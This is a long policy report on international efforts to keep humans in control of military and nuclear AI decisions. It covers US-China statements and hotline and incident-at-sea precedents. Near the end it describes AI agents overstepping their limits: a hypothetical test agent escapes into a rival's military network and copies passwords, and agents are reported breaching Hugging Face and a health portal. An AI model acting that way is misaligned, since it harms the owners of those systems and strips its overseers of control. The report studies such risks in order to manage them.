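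One would expect Trump to be confident whether he is caught in the trap or his position is secure. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and by Canfil's reasoning he may not know either. The argument probably fits nuclear command better than AI in general, because rival governments can try out the many models that companies release to the public, but they cannot see what software another state's officers use to assess a warning.

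Some researchers think the technology moves too fast for rules. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that frontier AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that governments like to keep their options open early on, but considers such obstacles "frequently overstated". It argues that military risk depends on how quickly armed forces can absorb AI into their training and routines. That takes years, so an agreement reached now would not be obsolete within months. This argument is convincing for the formal adoption of new systems, but less so for informal use, since a staff officer needs only an afternoon to start using a language model to summarise reports.

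### Defining a general-purpose technology

AI is harder for diplomats to count than missiles because the term covers a large family of techniques. The 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that definitions vary widely and adopts a "catch-all term". The same language model can also be used both for everyday tasks and to draft a list of military targets.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues from research on earlier arms control that limits work best on a technology whose military form is easy to tell apart from its civilian form and which is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles meet both conditions, but AI meets neither, so the paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

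That conclusion is persuasive for AI in general but much less so for nuclear command, where states can define the decision without defining the software. The Assembly's demand for human control in resolution 80/23 applies whether or not a command system uses AI. The CCW experts, including those from Russia and the United States, also agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons once their governments allowed them to work on one. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* blames a lack of political will and trust more than technical difficulty. It notes that many people doubted nuclear inspections could work before Washington and Moscow spent decades negotiating them.

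### Mandates and forum shopping

There are many forums because governments built separate bodies for conventional and nuclear weapons long before AI mattered to either, and diplomats still work within them. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, similarly complains that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, while the Council now has to discuss software that changes faster than diplomats can agree.

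History is only part of the explanation, though, because states keep creating new divisions of this kind. When the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, members excluded military uses from its mandate, although no earlier treaty required them to. The Conference on Disarmament has a mandate broad enough to discuss AI in nuclear command, but its members have not used it to negotiate anything on the subject.

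Governments also engage in forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the body where they have the most influence, or setting up a new one if none will do. Russia's switch between consensus in Geneva and a majority vote in New York is the clearest case. The United States launched its own declaration at another country's summit in 2023 and now prefers to talk to China directly. China told the Security Council in November 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. China can count on more support from developing countries at the UN than at a meeting of American allies.

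Supporters of strict rules also choose forums that suit them. Mexico took the issue of nuclear command to the General Assembly, where no nuclear-armed state has a veto. Austria and others, unable to get the progress they wanted on autonomous weapons in Geneva, have sought it there too. They would say they moved only because other states had blocked them elsewhere, and the record mostly supports this.

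Some choices of forum are not tactical. The Netherlands invited companies to the first REAIM summit because they build much of the technology. A choice is tactical if the government drops its view of procedure when that view works against it. Russia does this, and so, to a lesser degree, does the United States. In 2023 the United States said it would not support a process parallel to the CCW, but in the same year it opened its own Political Declaration, which also covers autonomy in weapons.

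### Distrust between nuclear and non-nuclear states

Non-nuclear states have heard promises of disarmament since 1968, and many suspect that a separate agreement on safe AI would make nuclear weapons look more acceptable. Resolution 80/23 addresses that fear by asking for human control only until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Officials in nuclear-armed states can easily read the same wording as a disguised disarmament campaign, especially when it comes from parties to the prohibition treaty.

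This suspicion helps explain why France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a text so close to their own pledge. It may also have kept the subject out of the NPT, a natural forum for it, where arguments over disarmament have already caused several review conferences to fail.

However, the quarrel over disarmament does not explain why the P5 have not adopted a common sentence on human control at their own meetings, where non-nuclear states such as Mexico and Austria, and campaigners, are absent. Distrust among the nuclear powers must account for that. Nor does the quarrel explain why the United States and Russia voted against the resolution on military AI in general, which does not call on any state to give up a weapon.

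### Does fragmentation do harm?

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources, which come under separate agreements on farming, trade, patents and the environment. They found that countries unhappy with the rules in one body promoted conflicting rules in another. Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011 and were more hopeful. They argued that when interests differ too much for one comprehensive treaty, loosely linked institutions can adapt more easily, and groups of states can move ahead on the parts they agree on.

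Under this theory, we should therefore expect both evasion and progress. Klein and Patrick, who apply it to AI, argue that different bodies can divide the work, choose suitable members and make progress without a treaty, but can also leave gaps, duplicate one another and give rivals more room for forum shopping. They treat cyberspace as a warning of how far discord among major powers can fragment a field.

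Governments can evade limits on military AI by saying that they support human control but that the details belong elsewhere. The EU's AI Act leaves the regulation of lethal force to international law, the CCW parties keep postponing such law, and resolution 80/23 refers the search for confidence-building measures back to the existing forums.

There has also been progress of the kind Keohane and Victor had in mind. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control. The NPT conference failed, but dozens of other states later adopted the promise's wording at the Seoul summit. If there had been only one forum, the promise might have been lost when the conference failed, although its adoption in Seoul gave it no legal force.

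States have made little progress even where they put a subject in one forum, which suggests that fragmentation is not the main cause of the weak results. The Conference on Disarmament includes all nine nuclear-armed states but still has not started its talks on fissile material. The CCW was the single main forum for autonomous weapons for most of the past decade, with little more success. Both bodies require consensus, so they do not show what a forum with majority voting would achieve. But states that refuse to be outvoted are unlikely to join a body with power over their nuclear command. Most of the disagreement now spread across several forums would carry over to a single one.

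Fragmentation itself still does some harm. In the invented crisis between Northland and Southland, a conventional missile strikes a communications hub that also serves nuclear forces. A CCW protocol could cover the missile if the missile were autonomous, and a nuclear forum could cover the command system, but the danger comes from the connection between them. REAIM and the General Assembly can discuss that connection, but neither can make rules about it. Fragmentation also strains small foreign ministries, which have to send the same few experts to The Hague, Geneva and New York.

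The greater harm may be that nobody has brought together what states already agree on. Seven nuclear-armed states have promised to leave nuclear decisions to humans, but they did so at different times and in different words, in a conference paper, a summit document, a joint statement and explanations of votes. No document carries all seven names, though their positions on this point may be close enough for a common text, which a single forum could help them write. A forum would help much less with warning software and the advice that leaders receive, because governments disagree about how much to promise on those issues.

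## What have the United States and China agreed?

In November 2024 the United States and China made a joint promise on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which each government published in nearly the same words. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Two months later, an American official described a broader understanding about military decisions, but Chinese state media described the same conversation in much more general terms.

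### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. In its summary, the United States described an exchange about AI safety in which it raised concerns about misuse of the technology, including by China. In its own, China called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

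That year, each country co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on civilian AI. The more important result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout contained almost the same words. Both governments also wrote that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

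The sentence covers only the decision, not the software that informs it. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had such control, so neither had to change anything. But because the two texts match, neither government can easily claim that the other misreported the conversation.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Under President Donald Trump, the United States and China went through a trade war and then a truce, and the AI talks resumed as part of the trade negotiations. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit led to a Board of Trade, which works on tariff cuts, and a similar body for investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington summits, but the specific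 AI measures date from September.

The first session of the new AI dialogue took place in the United States that month, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's Ministry of Commerce said the two sides held it during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. It was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, but officials from the two governments had already held one in Geneva.

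Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for dealing with serious incidents. China announced the same two measures. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the state news agency, describes them as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents".

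The difference in names comes from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but Xinhua kept the usual one. The choice of term could matter because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. A government wanting to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary targeting program could argue that the program was not superintelligent. Neither government has suggested it reads the term so narrowly, and American officials seem to use SI to mean AI.

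The White House did not say when the channel would start operating, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom. It also did not name the agencies that would run the channel, the Arabic news site Arab 48 (2026) reported. Before the summit, Bessent gave the examples of out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Either country could suffer these without the other intending it, which makes them easier to discuss than the two countries' weapons.

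Accounts also differ on how firm the agreement was. Xinhua reported that the governments had agreed to establish the channel, but The Straits Times later wrote that they had agreed in principle to "explore" a way to notify each other of serious incidents, and that its scope and operation were still unclear. The Straits Times description seems closer to what existed in November.

The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials followed up separately with the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon did not disclose any specific agreements.

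This division of labour affects what the AI dialogue can achieve. The Foreign Ministry led China's delegation in Geneva in 2024. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that when a journalist asked in October 2026 when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department. Bessent and He, who lead the new dialogue, are powerful and have direct access to their presidents. But the people who know how a missile warning reaches a president work in the armed forces, and they are unlikely to discuss it in an economic negotiation.

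### What happened around 11 November?

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the administration had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He was describing the September agreement, and no session took place that day. Some news outlets reported on 11 November that the dialogue had just begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, attributed the news to Bessent.

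In the speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

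Testing before release mainly concerns companies and civilian regulators, and has little to do with nuclear command. The two sides could still bring military uses into the discussion by interpreting the phrase "human judgement" to include them. Testing could become the most productive part of the talks. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

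United Daily News reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether they held it.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

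Xinhua's account is much more general. It reported that Xi told Trump their countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua did not present Xi's proposal as a joint commitment. The reported proposal does not mention military decisions, autonomy or major operations, so "human control" could refer to weapons, but it could equally refer to chatbots, power grids or a future system that escapes its developers.

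The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have accepted the wording that Bessent described, while Chinese officials published only a general version. Alternatively, Bessent may have described a friendly exchange about human control as something more definite than either president intended. Neither government put the military understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

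Bessent is a better source on the agreement than his title of Treasury secretary suggests. He is the lead American official on relations with China, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes, and he travelled to Asia with Trump. But the Treasury does not command forces or write military doctrine.

Trump spoke more loosely, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and telling Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, asked the White House for more information about the agreement but received no reply before publication (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

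The Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika (2026) reported that Bessent also said the presidents had discussed how to curb the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not connect that discussion with the one on AI. The Lima sentence explicitly covers the decision to launch a nuclear strike. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding covers it only by implication, because a nuclear strike would count as a major military action by any definition.

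The table shows how much the wordings differ.

| Occasion | Decisions covered | Who stated it | Does the other side's text match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None | Each government in its own readout | No; there was no common text |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments in their readouts | Yes, almost word for word |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | No specific decisions; later accounts mention communication about AI risks | News accounts of the combined summit results | No matching text on military decisions |
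| Washington summit, September 2026 | None; a dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments | Largely; the American text refers to "super intelligence", the Chinese to AI |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | None specifically; human judgement "in command of this technology" | The United States | No matching Chinese text |
| Shenzhen, as Bessent described it | "Any military decisions" and "major military actions" | Bessent, in a television interview | No; Xinhua's wording is more general |
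| Shenzhen, as Xinhua described it | None specifically; AI should remain "under human control" | China | Only on the general idea of human control |

### What the words leave open

Bessent's three sentences set different rules. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign, and drones then choose and attack targets by themselves for a week. The campaign would satisfy the sentence about launching, because a person launched it. It would break the sentence about "any military decisions" if nobody took part in the individual strikes. It might break the ban on autonomy for "major military actions", depending on whether the action is the whole campaign or a single strike.

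**"Major"** could refer to the number of weapons, the importance of the target or the likely consequences, and an attack can be major by one measure and minor by another. In the invented crisis, Southland's generals might consider their missile attack on the air base limited, while Northland would consider it major because the base also serves its nuclear forces. If the two governments do not say whose assessment counts, each can describe its own autonomous attacks as minor.

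"Involved" sets a lower standard than "in control". It covers an officer who studies the evidence before approving each strike, but also one who watches a screen and has four seconds to stop an attack that the software has already chosen. Read generously, it could even include the person who switched the system on that morning. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" adds to the confusion by suggesting that the machine decides and a person merely takes part. There is no official text to consult, and it would be unfair to read Bessent's remarks on live television as closely as a treaty.

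The word "decision" excludes most of the work that AI already does for armed forces. If a program identifies a target, estimates civilian deaths and recommends a weapon, the decision still counts as human as long as an officer gives the final command. None of the American and Chinese statements limits such advice, even though officers may follow it without question.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA something similar. He agreed with the principle of human involvement but warned that commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations in wartime unless states clearly define which decisions humans must make. He said the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. He also thought experts had not yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that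 governments should do so before a disaster forces them to.

The statements also lack the usual terms of an agreement. None is legally binding, and none lists the weapons or command systems it covers, sets a deadline, requires either country to report what it has done, or provides for consequences if one side breaks its commitments. Nor do they include a method for checking compliance, though researchers have proposed some.

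The United States could strengthen its side of the promise through domestic law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed either. Unlike a remark about a meeting between two presidents, a statute would bind future administrations until Congress changed it.

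### Chip restrictions alongside the talks

While the United States was discussing shared risks with China, it was also trying to slow China's progress in AI. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China because it fears they would strengthen China's armed forces and AI industry. Bessent said in November that the H200, which he called a second-tier product, was the most advanced chip China could buy from the American company Nvidia with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips.

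On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The new measures restrict that remote access and increase scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. According to Mint, Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was also the official who described the Shenzhen understanding to the public.

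Beijing warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Asked about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao Ning said that states should not form closed and exclusive circles, the Chinese news site Hangzhou.com.cn (2026) reported. China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, however, did not mention chips. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that this was unsurprising because Beijing wanted to emphasise the general direction of relations.

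Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China in AI and agreeing with it on military use. He told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, partly to defend itself against cyberattacks that use Chinese models, and that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Rivals can agree on how to use a weapon while competing to build better ones, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. If the Shenzhen understanding exists as Bessent described it, it restricts what either army may let software do, unlike the chip controls, which limit what China can build.

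The two policies still affect each other. To show that a person controls a weapon, a state may have to reveal something about how the weapon works. Chinese officials have less reason to reveal this to a government that is trying to restrict their access to computing power. American officials have reason to fear that talks on testing will help China catch up. The disagreement over chips need not prevent a brief joint statement about human control, but it makes a detailed agreement harder to reach.

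### Empty words or a useful principle?

Critics can argue that these promises do not stop either government from doing anything it wanted to do. Neither has said it wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Bessent's version is broader, but terms like "major" and "involved" leave both armies free to continue their plans. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones. Neither those plans nor the Chinese effort to speed up decisions would have to change as long as a person approves the start of each major operation.

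Trump gave critics further grounds for doubt when he told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this is unlikely to accept limits that might make him lose the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still considered dialogue useful because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

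One argument that the promises have some value is that two successive US administrations, which disagree about almost everything else in this field, have both supported the principle of human involvement. The Trump administration reversed the American position on military AI at the UN but kept the 2022 nuclear pledge, and in November 2026 Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as an achievement of Trump's trip.

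The promise may also have survived because it does not require any army to give up a program, which makes it easy for the next president to keep. The general idea of human control has survived, but the reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not repeat the sentence from Lima. The claim of continuity would be much stronger if Trump and Xi had reaffirmed that sentence in writing.

Even so, an easy promise can help officials who want to do more. An American officer can now ask a Chinese counterpart what "human control" means in a particular situation, and the Chinese officer can ask the same about the new American command. Neither has to persuade the other that the subject is legitimate. Bessent's version would also extend the discussion from nuclear weapons to conventional operations. That would help because a conventional attack on shared bases or cables could start a nuclear crisis.

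Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that an important measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. An obvious first step for the Shenzhen understanding would be for both governments to publish the same sentence about it, as they did after Lima. Trump and Xi were expected to have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

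## What can hotlines and incident agreements do?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a modest step. Erica Lonergan points out in War on the Rocks that it has no enforcement or verification and will not slow AI development or change the balance of AI power between the two countries. She therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

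Such measures give a rival an easy way to tell an accident or an exercise from an attack. Missile tests are the simplest case. A radar operator who sees a launch cannot tell at first whether it is a test or an attack. If the other government gave notice the day before that it would fire one missile from that site towards an empty stretch of ocean, the operator can compare the launch with the notice. Giving notice takes almost no effort and does not limit a government's missiles. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that narrow, clearly defined agreements between two states on such notices have been durable and successful. These agreements help only governments that want to avoid a war, since one planning a surprise attack could send a false notice.

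### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to Electrospaces (2012), a blog about communications systems. By the time the White House had drafted a reply, the Soviet government had sent a second, tougher message. Both leaders ended up communicating through the news media.

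The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Each promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link was a telegraph line with a radio backup, not the red telephone of popular imagination, and text gave leaders time to read carefully before they answered. President Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" that day.

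According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators thought it unnecessary to list in advance every situation that would justify using the hotline. They wanted to reserve it for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. This vagueness did little harm, because the leaders who used the hotline could recognise an emergency themselves. An AI channel would need clearer triggers, because it would depend on engineers and duty officers noticing that something had gone wrong and knowing they had to report it.

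During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean to Moscow. Leaders used it again in the 1973 war, and Freeman and McFarland (2026) count dozens of uses in all in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. Nobody can show that it prevented a war, but the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971 and fax machines in 1984, when their relations were poor. They would hardly have done so if they had thought the line was useless.

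### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A hotline helps after an incident, whereas the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to make incidents rarer. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the text because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

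The agreement sets rules for how commanders behave when they meet. According to FAS, ships must take steps to avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations, and a ship spying on another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Ships manoeuvring close together use accepted international signals so that each captain knows what the other is about to do, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

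After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet once a year to review the incidents. Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers managed it instead of career diplomats. Some of the officers had sailed, or would later sail, under its rules.

The review faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. Senior American naval officers considered postponing that year's review in Moscow, but a Pentagon legal adviser argued that the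 review was the right place to seek redress. The delegation went but declined the usual sightseeing, and its Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect, according to Pedrozo (2012). Some of that fall may reflect improved relations in the early 1970s. But in 1985, after relations had worsened again, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He had also explained how the review helped. When the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, the Soviets stopped it, and when the Soviets objected to the way American pilots joined up with their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman ran one of the two navies and was not neutral, but his account is more believable because it includes a concession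 by his own side.

The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. Soviet ships bumped American warships off Crimea in 1988, and two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in 2016, as the U.S. Naval Institute describes. But the two navies were still holding their annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

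Other navies copied the arrangement from 1986. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Norway and Turkey. Each signed separately with Moscow, so the agreements spread without a conference or common treaty.

### Why Beijing often does not answer

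The United States and China already have several hotlines and agreements. They agreed on regular maritime safety talks and a presidential telephone link in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008, two sets of voluntary rules on military activities and encounters in 2014, and a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. But Chinese officials have rarely used these links in a crisis.

After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, and the Chinese ministry said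 Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Freeman and McFarland also describe a 2016 case that bears directly on autonomous weapons, in which a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them.

One call succeeded in autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might stage a military crisis before the US election. The American general Mark Milley used the defence telephone link to assure them that Trump would not. Senior commanders also spoke in September 2024, after months of delay. China is evidently willing to use such links when its leaders see a reason to.

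Many Chinese officials and scholars regard crisis channels as "seatbelts for speeders". They think a hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, so more of them will come. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said in 2021 that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while increasing its military presence in the region. Chinese negotiators would rather discuss the policies they think cause crises, such as American support for Taiwan.

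The objection has some force. Soviet and American ships shadowed each other, so safer encounters benefited both navies. But American forces patrol near China far more often than Chinese forces patrol near the United States, so a rule that makes close approaches safer would mainly benefit the United States. AI incidents could affect the two countries more equally, because an AI agent in either country can reach the other's networks. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese armed forces argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

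Analysts disagree about what China's silence means. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* interprets it as a deliberate signal that Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, an August 2026 manual that draws on more than 15 years of simulations with Chinese participants, offers a more practical explanation: Chinese leaders do not respond until they have agreed among themselves on what caused the crisis and how to handle it. One of the first things they ask is whether the event could plausibly have been an accident.

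An American president would be unwise to rely on the first explanation, because leaders are also silent while they argue about whether to retaliate. If the Quincy Institute is right, early information about an accident could help even when nobody in Beijing answers the phone, because it would reach Chinese leaders while they were still deciding what had happened.

### Rules for machines that meet

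Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). They reason that a human captain understands an order like "defend our claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when it no longer fits the situation. A rival who sees the vessel turn sharply towards them cannot tell whether an admiral ordered the turn or the software produced it.

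The proposed agreement would set rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft. States would also notify each other of deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. The agreement need not be legally binding, but states would have to put it in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

Ideally, the rules would enforce themselves, because breaking them would hurt the state that broke them. For example, if every country programmed its drones to fire only when fired upon and said so publicly, nobody would gain by shooting first. States could also mark autonomous vessels with lights, paint or radio signals, or keep them out of certain areas. But off-limits areas would be most useful in disputed waters, where governments would find it hardest to agree on them.

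Foreign governments can watch how a drone behaves, even though they cannot inspect its code. If the rule is to stay 500 metres from another ship, radar can show whether the drone complied.

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge the weaknesses of such agreements. The old rules for attacking merchant ships collapsed in the First World War because a submarine that surfaced to obey them risked being sunk. Incidents between American and Chinese forces continued after the agreements of 1998 and 2014. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the existing understandings ambiguous and voluntary, and notes that the two sides interpret key terms differently.

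The proposal suits drones much better than software. Unlike a ship, an AI agent inside a computer network has no flag or position. Both crews can see an encounter between ships, but the victim may be the only one who knows that an agent is in its network.

### An agent in the wrong network

Northland and Southland, the invented rivals from the earlier crisis, can show what a channel would add in such a case. This time relations are tense, but neither side has fired. Southland's cyber command is testing an AI agent on a replica of a Northland military network. A configuration error lets the agent reach the internet and enter the real network, which carries supply orders and some data from missile-warning radars. In 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said another had breached a government health portal, according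 to VOA.

| Minute | Without a working channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters Northland's network and starts copying passwords. | The same. |
| 4 | Northland's technicians find an intruder near the warning data and trace it to a Southland military address. | The same, but Northland's duty officer also sends Southland a text asking whether the intruder is theirs. Southland's terminal confirms receipt. |
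| 6 | Northland's defensive software automatically probes the server the intruder came from. | The same. |
| 8 | Southland's officers notice the probes, do not connect them with the test, and report an attack. | Southland's duty officer asks every unit that is running AI agents to check them. |
| 12 | Northland's diplomats call Southland's embassy, where nobody has heard of the test. | Engineers find the error and stop the agent. |
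| 15 | Northland's generals fear that Southland is about to blind the radars, and propose moving the mobile missiles. | Southland replies that nobody ordered the intrusion, that the agent stopped at minute 12, and which accounts it used. |
| 20 | The launchers leave their garages, and Southland's satellites see them. | Northland's technicians confirm that the activity has stopped and close the accounts. |
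| 30 | Southland raises its own alert. | Northland's missiles stay in their garages while officers check the radar data by hand. |

Southland is in the best position to explain the incident, but its officers may be the last to realise that the agent is theirs, so the channel must also let the victim ask. If the agent had belonged to a company, Southland's duty officer might not have known whom to contact. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thought the channel would need its own technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

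However, the leaders should not have to approve the first message. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a call on China's military hotlines normally goes through four stages: notification, agreement to talk, scheduling and the conversation itself. The response window is 48 hours, which is 96 times as long as the whole crisis in the table. The exception is the hotlines between Chinese and Indian battalions and brigades on their disputed border, where local commanders can speak immediately.

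A text link might suit the Chinese system better than a telephone. Freeman and McFarland endorse a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without replying formally. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggests a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A government could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" would probably be the most useful message, because an officer can truthfully send it within minutes. China's leaders would have to authorise such messages in advance, since Chinese officials who deal directly with foreigners risk accusations of foreign influence.

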